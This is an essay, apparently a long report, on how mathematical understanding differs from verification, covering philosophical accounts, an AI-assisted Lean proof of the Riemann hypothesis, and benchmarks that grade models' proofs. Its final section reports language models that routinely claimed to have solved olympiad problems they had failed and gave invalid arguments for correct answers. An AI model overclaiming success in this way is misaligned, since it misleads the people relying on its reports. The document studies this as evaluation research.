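Woodward meant his criterion for causes, and it is not obvious how to apply it to mathematics. Nobody can say what would have happened if 9 had not divided 123,456,789, because that is impossible. But we can ask about other numbers or other notations. If people wrote numbers in base eight, adding up the digits would test for divisibility by 7, because every power of eight is one more than a multiple of seven. Someone who knows why the base-ten rule works can quickly work this out.

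However, a system can answer many such questions without an explanation. A program that only does long division can work out what would happen if the last digit were 8 by dividing again. Asked which rearrangements of the nine digits are divisible by 9, it could try all 362,880 and correctly answer "all of them". It would fail only when the question covers more cases than it can try, such as all numbers whose digits add up to 45, of which there are infinitely many because they can contain any number of zeros. What-if questions are therefore a good test of understanding only if the system can't answer them by recalculating.

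### Seeing why the steps are there

Poincaré observed in 1908 that most readers of a proof want to know why its steps come in that order, and that until they know, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

An example in Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, shows what such readers are missing. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². The general formula is

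(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

and anyone can verify it by multiplying out both sides. But to get from left to right, the written proof adds and subtracts 2abcd, and nothing in it indicates why anybody would do that. In the Gaussian integers, a² + b² is the product of a + bi and a − bi, and (a + bi)(c + di) comes to (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. The two squares in the formula come from the two parts of this number.

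A reader who sees this can do more than before. Replacing c + di with c − di gives a second way to write the product, which for 65 is 8² + 1². The same idea, with a square root of −2 in place of i, shows that products of numbers of the form a² + 2b² also have that form. Avigad holds that mathematical understanding consists in such abilities. In 2008 he had listed some that go with understanding a proof, including the abilities to

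- give an outline of it;
- separate its key or novel points from the routine ones;
- say why certain steps are natural or to be expected.

He now adds that understanding a proof involves being able to discover it and others like it. He deliberately leaves open who or what has these abilities. It could be a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a community of mathematicians.

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, describe how a reader acquires the abilities. On their account, a person understands a proof if and only if they have been able to reconstruct the plan behind it. The plan is a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. This branches into intentions to prove simpler things, and so on down to single inferences. The reader has to recover the tree and reproduce, by their own reasoning, the decision behind every branching. Someone who does this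 for only part of the tree understands the proof in part, and one can say which part.

Their main example is a proof about finite groups that James McKay published in 1959. One such group consists of the six ways of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself: doing nothing, two rotations and three reflections. The proof shows that if a prime p divides the number of moves in a group, then p also divides the number of moves that have no overall effect when done p times. The triangle has three such moves for p = 3 (doing nothing and the two rotations) and four for p = 2 (doing nothing and the three reflections).

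McKay's proof starts with every list of p moves that cancel out when carried out in order. A group with n moves has n to the power p − 1 such lists, because one can choose every move freely except the last, which has to undo the others. Putting the first move of a list at the end gives a list that also cancels out. The lists therefore fall into sets of p, except for those that repeat a single move p times, each of which stands alone. The total number of lists is a multiple of p, so the number that stand alone must also be a multiple of p. For the triangle and p = 3, there are 36 lists, of which 33 form eleven sets of three and 3 stand alone.

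As with Zagier's proof, a reader can check all this and still wonder how anybody thought of it. Hamami and Morris think this is because the reader can't reproduce the first decision in the plan, which was to look at those lists. McKay's introduction explains that decision by starting with p = 2. In a table of all combinations of two moves, every row contains exactly one pair that cancels out. If a followed by b cancels out, so does b followed by a, so the cancelling pairs of different moves come in twos. The number of rows is even, so the number of moves that cancel themselves must be even too. Lists of p moves are the natural generalisation of the pairs in the table.

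Understanding a proof is not quite the same as understanding why its theorem is true. Hamami and Morris also discuss a proof that n² + 3n is always even. The proof treats even and odd n separately and factors out a 2 in each case. A reader can reconstruct this plan completely without noticing that n² + 3n is n(n + 3), and that one of n and n + 3 must be even. That surely explains better why n² + 3n is even. Hamami and Morris claim only that understanding a proof is most often a step towards understanding why the theorem holds.

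### Verifying without understanding

These accounts support an argument that Poincaré only sketched:

1. Verifying a proof takes no more than checking that each step follows from earlier ones.
2. Understanding a proof takes being able to say what its steps contribute and why they are there.
3. Checking that each step follows from earlier ones does not by itself give anyone this ability.
4. So one can verify a proof without understanding it.

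The description of verification in the first premise fits Lean's kernel exactly but doesn't fit people very well. A fully formal version of a research proof would be extremely long, and a single error would invalidate it. Avigad therefore suggests that mathematicians become confident in a proof by understanding it rather than by checking it formally. If he is right, a referee who didn't understand a long proof often couldn't verify it either. The argument would then apply mainly to machines and to proofs short enough for people to check line by line.

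Poincaré himself admits that some people say they understand a proof once they have checked it, which is a reason to doubt the second premise. But they may simply mean less by "understand." A more serious objection is that there may be no reason why the steps are there. Hamami and Morris held in an earlier paper, *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), that a proof inherits a plan from the way its author produced it. An author who found a proof by luck, or a program that found it by blind search, would have had no plan. In their later paper they reply that readers proceed as if there were a plan and can construct one where the author had none. They add that readers quite often come to understand a proof much better than its author did. This answers the objection, because what a step contributes to a proof does not depend on how anyone found it.

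The third premise is false for some easy proofs, such as the pairing proof for 1 + 2 + … + n, which hardly anyone could check without understanding the idea. But the conclusion requires only that checking sometimes fails to produce understanding, and Zagier's and McKay's proofs are good evidence that this happens. The case is stronger for the kernel. Hamami and Morris compare the decisions in a plan to the tactics of a proof assistant, which turn a goal into smaller goals. By that comparison, a Lean script is the closest thing to a plan in the process, and the kernel never receives the script.

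The argument therefore holds, but it shows only that a system can verify a proof without understanding it. A system that verifies proofs may also understand them by some other means, and the premises give no reason to doubt this.

### A computer made of dominoes

In November 2025 Gupta and Pruthi extended the argument from proofs to *world models*, internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules for how those states change. Researchers have found evidence of world models in language models. For example, they could read the position on the board from the internal activity of a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Some AI researchers take such findings as a sign that the models understand.

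Gupta and Pruthi's main counterexample comes from Douglas Hofstadter. It describes a network of dominoes that spring back up shortly after falling, so signals can run through it repeatedly. Someone places 641 dominoes in a row as the input and tips the first. Loops in the network then test whether 641 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If a divisor turns up, a row called the divisor stretch falls. If none does, another row, the prime stretch, falls.

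When the input is 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. One can say that each domino stayed up because its neighbour did. A world model of the dominoes would predict this correctly, but Gupta and Pruthi argue that it would miss the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

Woodward's criterion helps show what is missing. By running through the whole process again, the world model could predict that the divisor stretch would fall if the input were 642. But it could not predict in general which inputs leave the divisor stretch standing. Someone who knows that the network tests for primes can answer that immediately, and would give the same answer for a network built of water pipes.

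One could object that "641 is prime" could itself be a state in the model. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if researchers may add any abstraction they like as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model. It would be circular to say that a world model understands because understanding is one of its states.

This is a fair reply to someone who adds the state only after the model has failed. It is less convincing against a researcher who predicts in advance that a particular network represents primality and then looks for that representation, because the search could fail, as it could have for the Othello board. The domino example itself provides a better reply. The domino computer already has a state that corresponds to the input's being prime, since the prime stretch has fallen, yet nobody would say that it understands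 why the divisor stretch stayed up. A system therefore needs more than a state for the right property. It must also be able to use that state, for instance to explain, predict other cases or notice a mistake.

Gupta and Pruthi conclude only that finding a world model inside a system does not establish that the system understands. They explicitly do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

### Explanations as further outputs

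Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that if understanding shows itself in what a system can do, explaining may be just one more ability. Choi starts by distinguishing knowing from memorising. A table of products has to grow with the number of multiplications it covers, while the school method takes about 800 bits to write down, by Choi's estimate, and works for numbers of any length. On this definition, a system *knows* a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of genuinely different outputs it can produce grows without limit.

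Explaining an answer, then, takes the same ability as producing one. A system that produces answers may also produce justifications, which can be right or wrong like any other output. Choi considers the complaint that language models cannot explain themselves because they don't report the internal activity behind an answer. People don't report the activity of their neurons either. When someone asks "why did you say that?", they usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, and a model can supply these by the same process that produced the answer.

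This is a useful corrective to the idea that explaining requires some special ingredient. But a system that knows the answers will not necessarily know the explanations. Long division, as taught in school, meets Choi's definition for questions about divisibility but produces no justifications. To produce correct ones, a system would have to cover a larger domain, and it may succeed in one part of that domain and fail in another. Choi's view therefore allows for a machine that knows that something is true but not why, and whether a particular machine is like this is a question for ordinary testing.

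Choi's account of "why did you say that?" also does not clearly separate a request for reasons that make sense of an answer from a request for the reasons that produced it, though the two may differ. Choi does not claim to have accounted for understanding, which he identifies with the ability to construct or modify the mechanism behind the answers and leaves for future work.

### A machine that passes every test

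Suppose a machine has every ability that Hills and Avigad list. It answers what-if questions about new cases, outlines its proofs, picks out their key steps and corrects its mistakes. If understanding consists in these abilities, the machine understands, however it is built. This is Avigad's position, and it has the advantage of matching ordinary practice. Teachers judge whether a student understands complex analysis by which problems the student can solve and which theorems the student can apply correctly.

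The standard objection to equating understanding with abilities uses a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, now known as Blockhead. It contains a table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, so it would pass any test that fits into such a conversation. Yet it only looks up replies that somebody else worked out. If this machine doesn't understand, as most people would agree, then understanding depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on its abilities.

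But nobody could build Blockhead. Choi calculates that even for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that can answer such a range of questions must be doing something other than looking up replies. So the example shows that passing the tests is not the same as understanding, but it hardly weakens the tests as evidence of understanding. Choi's own definition includes a condition on what is inside the system, since it depends on the size of the system's description as well as on its outputs.

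A more realistic worry about real models is that they rely on a patchwork of rules of thumb, each good for some cases. Some researchers have interpreted the Othello model this way. Such a model can pass many tests, especially if its training text contained the questions. A model that has read McKay's introduction can repeat where the lists came from, much as the boy could repeat the chief's answers to a hundred further questions. To tell this apart from understanding, testers need unfamiliar cases that the rules of thumb don't cover, and researchers who build benchmarks on these abilities try to provide them. Testers can also look inside the model. Evidence can therefore show whether a system meets a condition on how it is organised.

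Grimm describes grasping as a kind of seeing with the mind, an idea he borrows from philosophers who attribute it to a special power of reason. Their accounts don't require this power to involve a conscious experience, but many people find it natural to think that it does. If understanding required an experience of insight, a machine could pass every test and still not understand, and no further test would settle the matter. The same would be true of other people, whom we credit with insight because of what they say and do. The experience also seems a poor guide to understanding, since students often feel that they have understood a proof until someone asks them about it.

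Someone who insists that knowing why requires the experience of understanding could argue that no machine knows why any theorem is true. The machine could still give correct explanations when asked, and mathematicians could learn from them why a theorem holds, just as they could from a colleague.

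## Machine proofs accepted before anyone could explain them

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, although none of them could yet explain it to the others. They had been arguing about less extreme cases for fifty years.

### Maps and right-angled triangles

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them. If it did, one could replace the arrangement with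 a smaller one, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original needs five.

Nobody could do the computer's part of the four-colour theorem's proof by hand. The philosopher Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof", because their belief now depended partly on a computer experiment. The mathematician Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls an intense debate about whether journals should publish such proofs, but thinks its outcome was never much in doubt. William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true.

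Later work made the four-color theorem more certain but hardly clearer, because the proofs still depend on checking a long list of cases. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check.

A 2016 proof doesn't even have a plan of this kind. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. They asked whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triangle has three sides of the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of their colours proves it. Adding 7,825 makes it impossible. That number is the long side of a triangle with shorter sides 625 and 7,800, and of another with shorter sides 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second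 pair blue, 7,825 can't be either colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to prove that every acceptable colouring of the smaller numbers leads to such a clash, and the proof took up 200 terabytes.

A program can check the whole proof, but a reader cannot learn from it why the clash first becomes unavoidable at 7,825. There may be no reason, in which case the proof is not missing an explanation.

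### Seventeen million lines

Few mathematicians would accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true for no reason. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for a large number x is never much more than the square root of x. For one million it guarantees an error below 550, and the actual error is about 130. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where this function equals zero has real part 1/2. Computers had located trillions of these zeros, all with real part 1/2, which was plenty of evidence for the hypothesis, but no one had proved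 it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 11, 21, 31. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have written in total, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

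The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declaring "full confidence" in the proof. They had satisfactory answers to all four of Buzzard's questions. The first, whether the formal statement means what it should, was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof, and several independent checkers accepted it.

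The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compile, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, the checker that had accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems involved.

Mathematicians could not read the proof that settled the question, while a proof written by a person was readable but failed. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers with AI models reported problems in it within hours. About ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett,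 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### What Alpöge could say about the proof

Alpöge's announcement contains the beginnings of an explanation. He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found a new way to prove an older analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue concerns the number of solutions to an equation when we keep only remainders on division by a prime. For the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 and the prime 101, we would expect about 101 solutions, and the theorem guarantees between 81 and 121. The error is again limited by a square root, here to at most twice the square root of 101, which is just over 20.

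Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, but some zeros count more than once. In (x − 3)², for example, the zero at 3 counts twice. If every solution is a zero of the polynomial that counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. The number of times a zero counts is its *multiplicity*, and derivatives reveal it, because at a double zero the derivative is zero too.

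This method is hard to use on the ordinary primes because whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge reports that he and Claude found a substitute in *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They linked theta lifts in a chain, and each one served as the multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links to control the primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other number theorists.

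In Hamami and Morris's terms for plans, the announcement gives the root of the tree and a few of the first branches. A reader learns which older proof to compare the new one with, what the obstacle was and roughly what replaced multiplicity, but not why the replacement works. Alpöge could not have added much more at that point. McBurnett quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admitted that he was no expert in the theory behind the later steps. Parts of his summary paraphrased an AI-written text, and he warned that those parts might make no sense.

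There was also a prose version, which Alpöge thought too poor to release. He first put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the following Monday he called that figure a "joke", and the real length was 60,000 pages. Reading it at five minutes a page would still take more than two years full-time. Alpöge recalled that the AI-written text opened its first theorem by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

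### The first two weeks of explaining

Mathematicians began to explain the proof almost at once, usually with the help of language models. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, both written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. In it he deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over the primes and their powers, and from two estimates that he proves using published theorems. He reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. He works through the simplest case in full but proves none of the hypotheses outright, so he does not prove the bound.

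Lean has checked a complete proof of the theorem, so these gaps in the explanation cast no doubt on whether it is true. At thirteen places, readers must for now accept a claim without knowing why it holds. The guide also needs to be checked against the code, because a written argument and a Lean proof of the same theorem can differ, as they did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

McBurnett describes other formats, including an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, which links a map of the proof to individual lines of code, and a 73-page account that Claude drafted under Jimmie Adriazola's direction. Adriazola lists the steps in it that are still taken on trust.

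The biggest change came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. Alpöge had already guessed that most of his version was unnecessary. Shortening the proof made it clearer only up to a point, and the edition Sernau's group made for people to read has about 300,000 lines.

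| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17 million lines of Lean | nothing |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines of Lean | nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines of Lean | nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | the steps it takes on trust |

At the end of November, the only complete versions of the proof in circulation were in code, since all the prose versions had gaps. By then Rubinstein had also written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre to hear it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

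### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao had seen this situation coming. In August, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. find a proof;
2. verify it;
3. write it up so that others can follow it;
4. have other mathematicians digest and accept it;
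5. work it into the definitive theory of the subject, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

When proofs were scarce, mathematicians seldom had to separate these stages. Whoever solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique, which others learned, taught and applied elsewhere, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of overall progress. Tao expects this to change because AI companies now aim directly at that number. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He expects a backlog at every stage, as proofs arrive faster than anyone can verify them, write them up or absorb them.

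For the Riemann hypothesis, the first stage took Alpöge and Claude months, the second took a day, and the third is under way. Tao says of results in this state that "a proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification. He suggests as a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

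By his own description, Alpöge could not have given such a talk on 20 November. He wrote that he had only taken a step and still intended to understand the argument and write it up properly. Tao does not doubt what a formal proof establishes. The two disagree only about whether to release a proof before or after understanding it and writing it up. Releasing this one early let other people join in, and five days later the proof was far shorter.

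Tao also warns that an explanation can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down. His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes as a young man. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. AI-written proofs tend to present easy and hard steps equally fluently. They also tend to explain trivial points at length and new ones only briefly, and the remark about numbers other than 1/2 is a fair example.

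Rough writing is only an indirect sign of difficulty, though, and an author can instead say which step is hard. A language model could do the same if it could tell the key steps from the routine ones, which Avigad counts as part of understanding a proof. Rubinstein's numbered hypotheses already give readers some warning of this kind, but they mark the steps he has not proved, which may not be the ones that were hard to find.

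Tao believes that the fourth stage needs human referees and that AI tools can help least with the fifth. Sernau's proof is early evidence against the second claim, because a group working with Claude replaced the first proof of a major theorem within a week. The evidence isn't strong, because by the "right" proof Tao means one that states the result in its natural generality and connects it to neighbouring results, and a proof can become two hundred times shorter without doing either.

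### Is it a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that an object like Alpöge's code serves the purpose of a proof. On their view, mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a result without relying on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. They argue that this requires people to be able to understand the proof and share its ideas with one another, which they cannot do with 17 million lines that nobody has read.

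De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians take much on trust, because they use results from fields in which they are not experts. Their argument therefore depends on what a reader could do in principle, and in principle a person could read Alpöge's code too. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than twenty years of full-time work. The compact edition would take five or six weeks at the same speed, though its lines are probably denser. So the complaint that no one person can check the proof became much weaker on 25 November, but the complaint that the code gives its readers no insight did not. Someone could check all 76,000 lines and learn as little from them as many readers learn from Zagier's one sentence.

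Their definition also implies that mathematicians now know the Riemann hypothesis to be true without having a proof of it. This is consistent, though it may sound absurd, because the verifier in a zero-knowledge protocol can be in the same position. De Toffoli and Duede could say that Alpöge released a certificate, and that the proof will exist once somebody can explain the ideas to a colleague. Those who call the code a proof can describe the same facts differently, so much of the dispute is about the meaning of "proof".

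The choice of word affects who gets the credit. In April, Bessis argued that the real work of mathematics is to find the right concepts, and that theorems served to test whether someone had found them. He calls the solution of a big conjecture a "cryptographic proof" that its author had found a new concept. He uses his own career as an example. He regards two definitions in an unpublished paper as his best work, but he owes his reputation to a conjecture he proved with one of them. Giving credit for theorems was fair as long as whoever proved a theorem had also found the concept behind it, and Bessis thinks AI has made this no longer true.

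The Riemann hypothesis only partly supports his view. The code arrived without an explanation, but if Alpöge's account is right, it relied on a conceptual innovation, the use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity, and some of that innovation was Claude's. As in the past, solving the conjecture indicated a new concept, but this time no person had fully mastered the concept when the proof came out.

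If proofs no longer guarantee understanding, universities and journals need something else to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned until now.

### Truth first, explanation later

For some purposes, mathematicians need to know only that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof establishes all their conclusions at once.

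One of these conditional theorems concerns Fermat's test, which cannot prove on its own that a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that a stricter form of the test can, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true and the test is run with enough different values of a. Eric Bach later showed that, for a number n, trying every a up to twice the square of n's natural logarithm is enough. For a number the size of F₇, which has 39 digits, that means about 16,000 values. Miller's method has therefore rested on a proved theorem since November, and people can use it without knowing what a theta lift is.

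People might then look for the explanation without hurry. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, but he does not doubt the result in the meantime. Knowing that a result is true can even make it easier to explain, much as knowing that a quantum circuit existed helped outsiders reconstruct it.

Past examples are less encouraging. Decades after Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians still had no proof of the four colour theorem that avoided a long list of cases. Mathematicians also have less reason to work on a result once it is known. Bessis learned this when he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped some young mathematician would write out the proof, but his claim to the theorem had removed the incentive.

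The Riemann hypothesis is too famous for this to happen to it, as the activity of late November showed, but it may well happen to less famous results. Even before the autumn, Tao noted that the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number of these, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they were not qualified to judge what they had submitted. Sanderson's proposal would partly remedy this by giving people a reason to explain what a machine has already proved.

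### Results that were easier to digest

Using a machine in a proof does not by itself make the proof obscure. On the day of Alpöge's release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. Alpöge was an author of all three, and all relied heavily on AI.

The best understood was the proof of a theorem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time even if no outside force acts on it. They wrote a readable proof and also formalized it in Lean. The next best understood was the proof of the same conclusion for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a computer construct an approximate solution that repeats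 itself on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao called their paper "technically human-readable" and in need of proper writing, but the strategy was broadly clear, and experts had expected that something like it might work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the least understood, because it existed only as Lean code.

The three cases differ in how much of the plan other mathematicians could see on the first day. For the Navier–Stokes equations, they had a paper and already knew the strategy. The Riemann proof seemed to draw on large parts of modern number theory, in a combination that few people had the background to follow. Tao expected that mathematicians would need some time to digest it, but he saw an advantage in having a human author to ask.

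A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, also from 2026, is even easier to understand. The conjecture is about transformations given by polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a transformation stretches area at each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial transformation undoes the first by subtracting x². The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that if the determinant of a polynomial transformation is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial transformation undoes it, in any number of dimensions.

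A single transformation with a constant non-zero determinant refutes this if it sends two different points to the same place, since nothing can then undo it. Anyone can check such an example with school algebra and some patience, or with a computer algebra program. The example is a certificate, and it also explains why the conjecture is false about as well as 7 × 13 explains why 91 is composite. A reader may still wonder where the polynomials came from, as readers of Zagier's proof wonder about his rule, or whether such transformations exist for some general reason. Nobody has to answer these further questions before accepting and using the counterexample.

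A single nontrivial zero off the critical line could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis just as simply. But the hypothesis is true of infinitely many zeros, so no single example could settle it.

### The code, its readers and Claude

Three claims about the Riemann proof are easy to confuse: that the released code does not explain the theorem, that no human understood the proof, and that Claude could not explain it.

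The claim about the code is right if explaining means giving someone understanding. Torres notes that the checks show the code proves the statement but "do not explain the proof", and nobody has described learning why the theorem is true by reading the 17 million lines from start to finish. The claim is less clearly right on an ontic account of explanation. Sernau's group made its shorter proof by rewriting that code, and Rubinstein drew on it for his guide, so whatever explains the theorem in their versions may already have been in the original.

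The claim about human understanding was nearly right on 20 November but has become less so since. Alpöge understood part of the plan, because he had chosen the general approach and knew which older argument it came from. By the end of the month, Rubinstein and Adriazola could state exactly which parts they had not yet worked out, which is progress. Neither had a complete explanation, though that may well change within months.

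Nothing in the record establishes that Claude could not explain the proof. Alpöge's story about the chain of theta lifts suggests that it could, because Claude proposed the chain's length based on what each lift was supposed to achieve, which sounds like knowing what each step is for. Late in November the company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of number systems, though for now the extension is conditional on three published theorems. Someone or something therefore understood the method well enough to use it in a new case, although it isn't clear how much of that work people did. However, Alpöge would not publish the 60,000 pages, and he suspected that some of the AI-written summary made no sense. This is evidence that the system explained badly on those occasions, but not that it would fail if an expert asked for a short account of the main idea and kept asking.

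The later guides also leave open whether the system that found the proof can explain it. Tao describes the model that Alpöge used as an internal one, while Rubinstein wrote his guide with three different systems, which had access to the finished proof. To find out, number theorists would have to question the original system and then try to use its answers on a related problem. None of the accounts by Rubinstein, McBurnett or Torres describes such a test.

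## Correct answers backed by faulty arguments

A model that gives an invalid argument for a true statement has not explained why it is true, however convincing the argument sounds. Since early 2025, researchers have been grading both the answers language models give to competition problems and the arguments they write for them. Researchers can use these grades to identify explanations that fail because the argument is invalid, but the grades do not measure explanation itself.

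### One shortcut, two problems

A model may be asked for the largest possible product of three non-negative numbers a, b and c that add up to 3. It may notice that the problem treats the numbers alike, set each of them to 1 and answer 1, which is right. Asked for the largest possible value of a² + b² + c², it may do the same and answer 3, which is the smallest possible value. The largest is 9, reached when the numbers are 3, 0 and 0.

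The shortcut works only once because averaging two unequal numbers increases the product but decreases the sum of squares. If a and b are each replaced by their average, the total is still 3, but ab rises by (a − b)²/4 and a² + b² falls by (a − b)²/2. The proof for the product also needs the fact that a largest value exists and is not zero. If two of the numbers differed at that maximum, averaging them would make the product larger, so all three must be equal. For the squares, (a + b + c)² is 9 and equals a² + b² + c² plus 2(ab + bc + ca). The second part is never negative, so the sum of squares is at most 9.

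A model's *final-answer score* is the share of problems it answers correctly, regardless of its arguments. A *proof score* is a grader's mark for the whole written argument. The shortcut gets full marks for its answer to the first problem and none for its answer to the second. A strict proof grader would give it almost no marks on either problem, because it covers only the case where the numbers are equal.

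### Marking the same models twice

By March 2025 the leading models were doing about as well as top students on the AIME, an American competition graded only on numerical answers. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts marked every solution out of 7. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May and added to the study late had the highest average total, 12.6 out of 42. Seven of the eleven models had average totals of 2 or less. The models' failed attempts nearly always included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

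Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of faulty arguments. A fairer test scores the same solutions first on the answer alone and then on the answer and argument together. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) did this with IneqMath, a set of 200 new problems much like the two above. Each requires finding the best constant in an inequality or the sign that belongs between two expressions. One language model judged the answer, and four more each checked for one kind of fault: generalising from special cases, leaving gaps, approximating without justification or miscalculating. Requiring solutions to pass all five checks, rather than just the answer check, lowered the scores of the 29 models tested by up to 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% under this requirement, and its successor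 o3 scored about 31%.

The judge for special cases checked for exactly the shortcut used in the worked problem, and its verdicts matched human labels on 91% of sample solutions. The judge for miscalculations matched only 71%, and a single wrong rejection is enough to fail a sound solution, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had thirteen former olympiad contestants and national-team finalists mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On 112 problems from an existing final-answer benchmark, the judges saw only solutions with the right answer and decided whether the argument was also valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores on these problems. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%.

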